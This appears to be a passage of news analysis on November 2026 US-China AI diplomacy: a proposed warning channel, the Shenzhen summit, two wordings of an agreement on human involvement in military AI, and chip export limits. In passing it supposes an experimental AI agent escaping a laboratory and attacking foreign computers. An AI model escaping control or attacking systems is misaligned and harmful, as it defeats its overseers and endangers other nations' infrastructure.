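Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems". A working channel could help with the false alarms that worry critics of MAIM. For example, if an experimental agent escaped from a laboratory and attacked foreign computers, a prompt warning could keep the other government from treating the attack as an act of war. But a week later, EconoTimes'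 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had still agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI.

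AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described that agreement in two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. An air defence system that fires automatically would break the first version but could comply with the second. The second could also allow an agent to choose individual targets after a general had ordered the attack. Neither version would slow the spread of agents in planning, where a person usually approves the result.

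The talks haven't stopped the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its latest limits on China's access to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these limits among the things that could strain the détente. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
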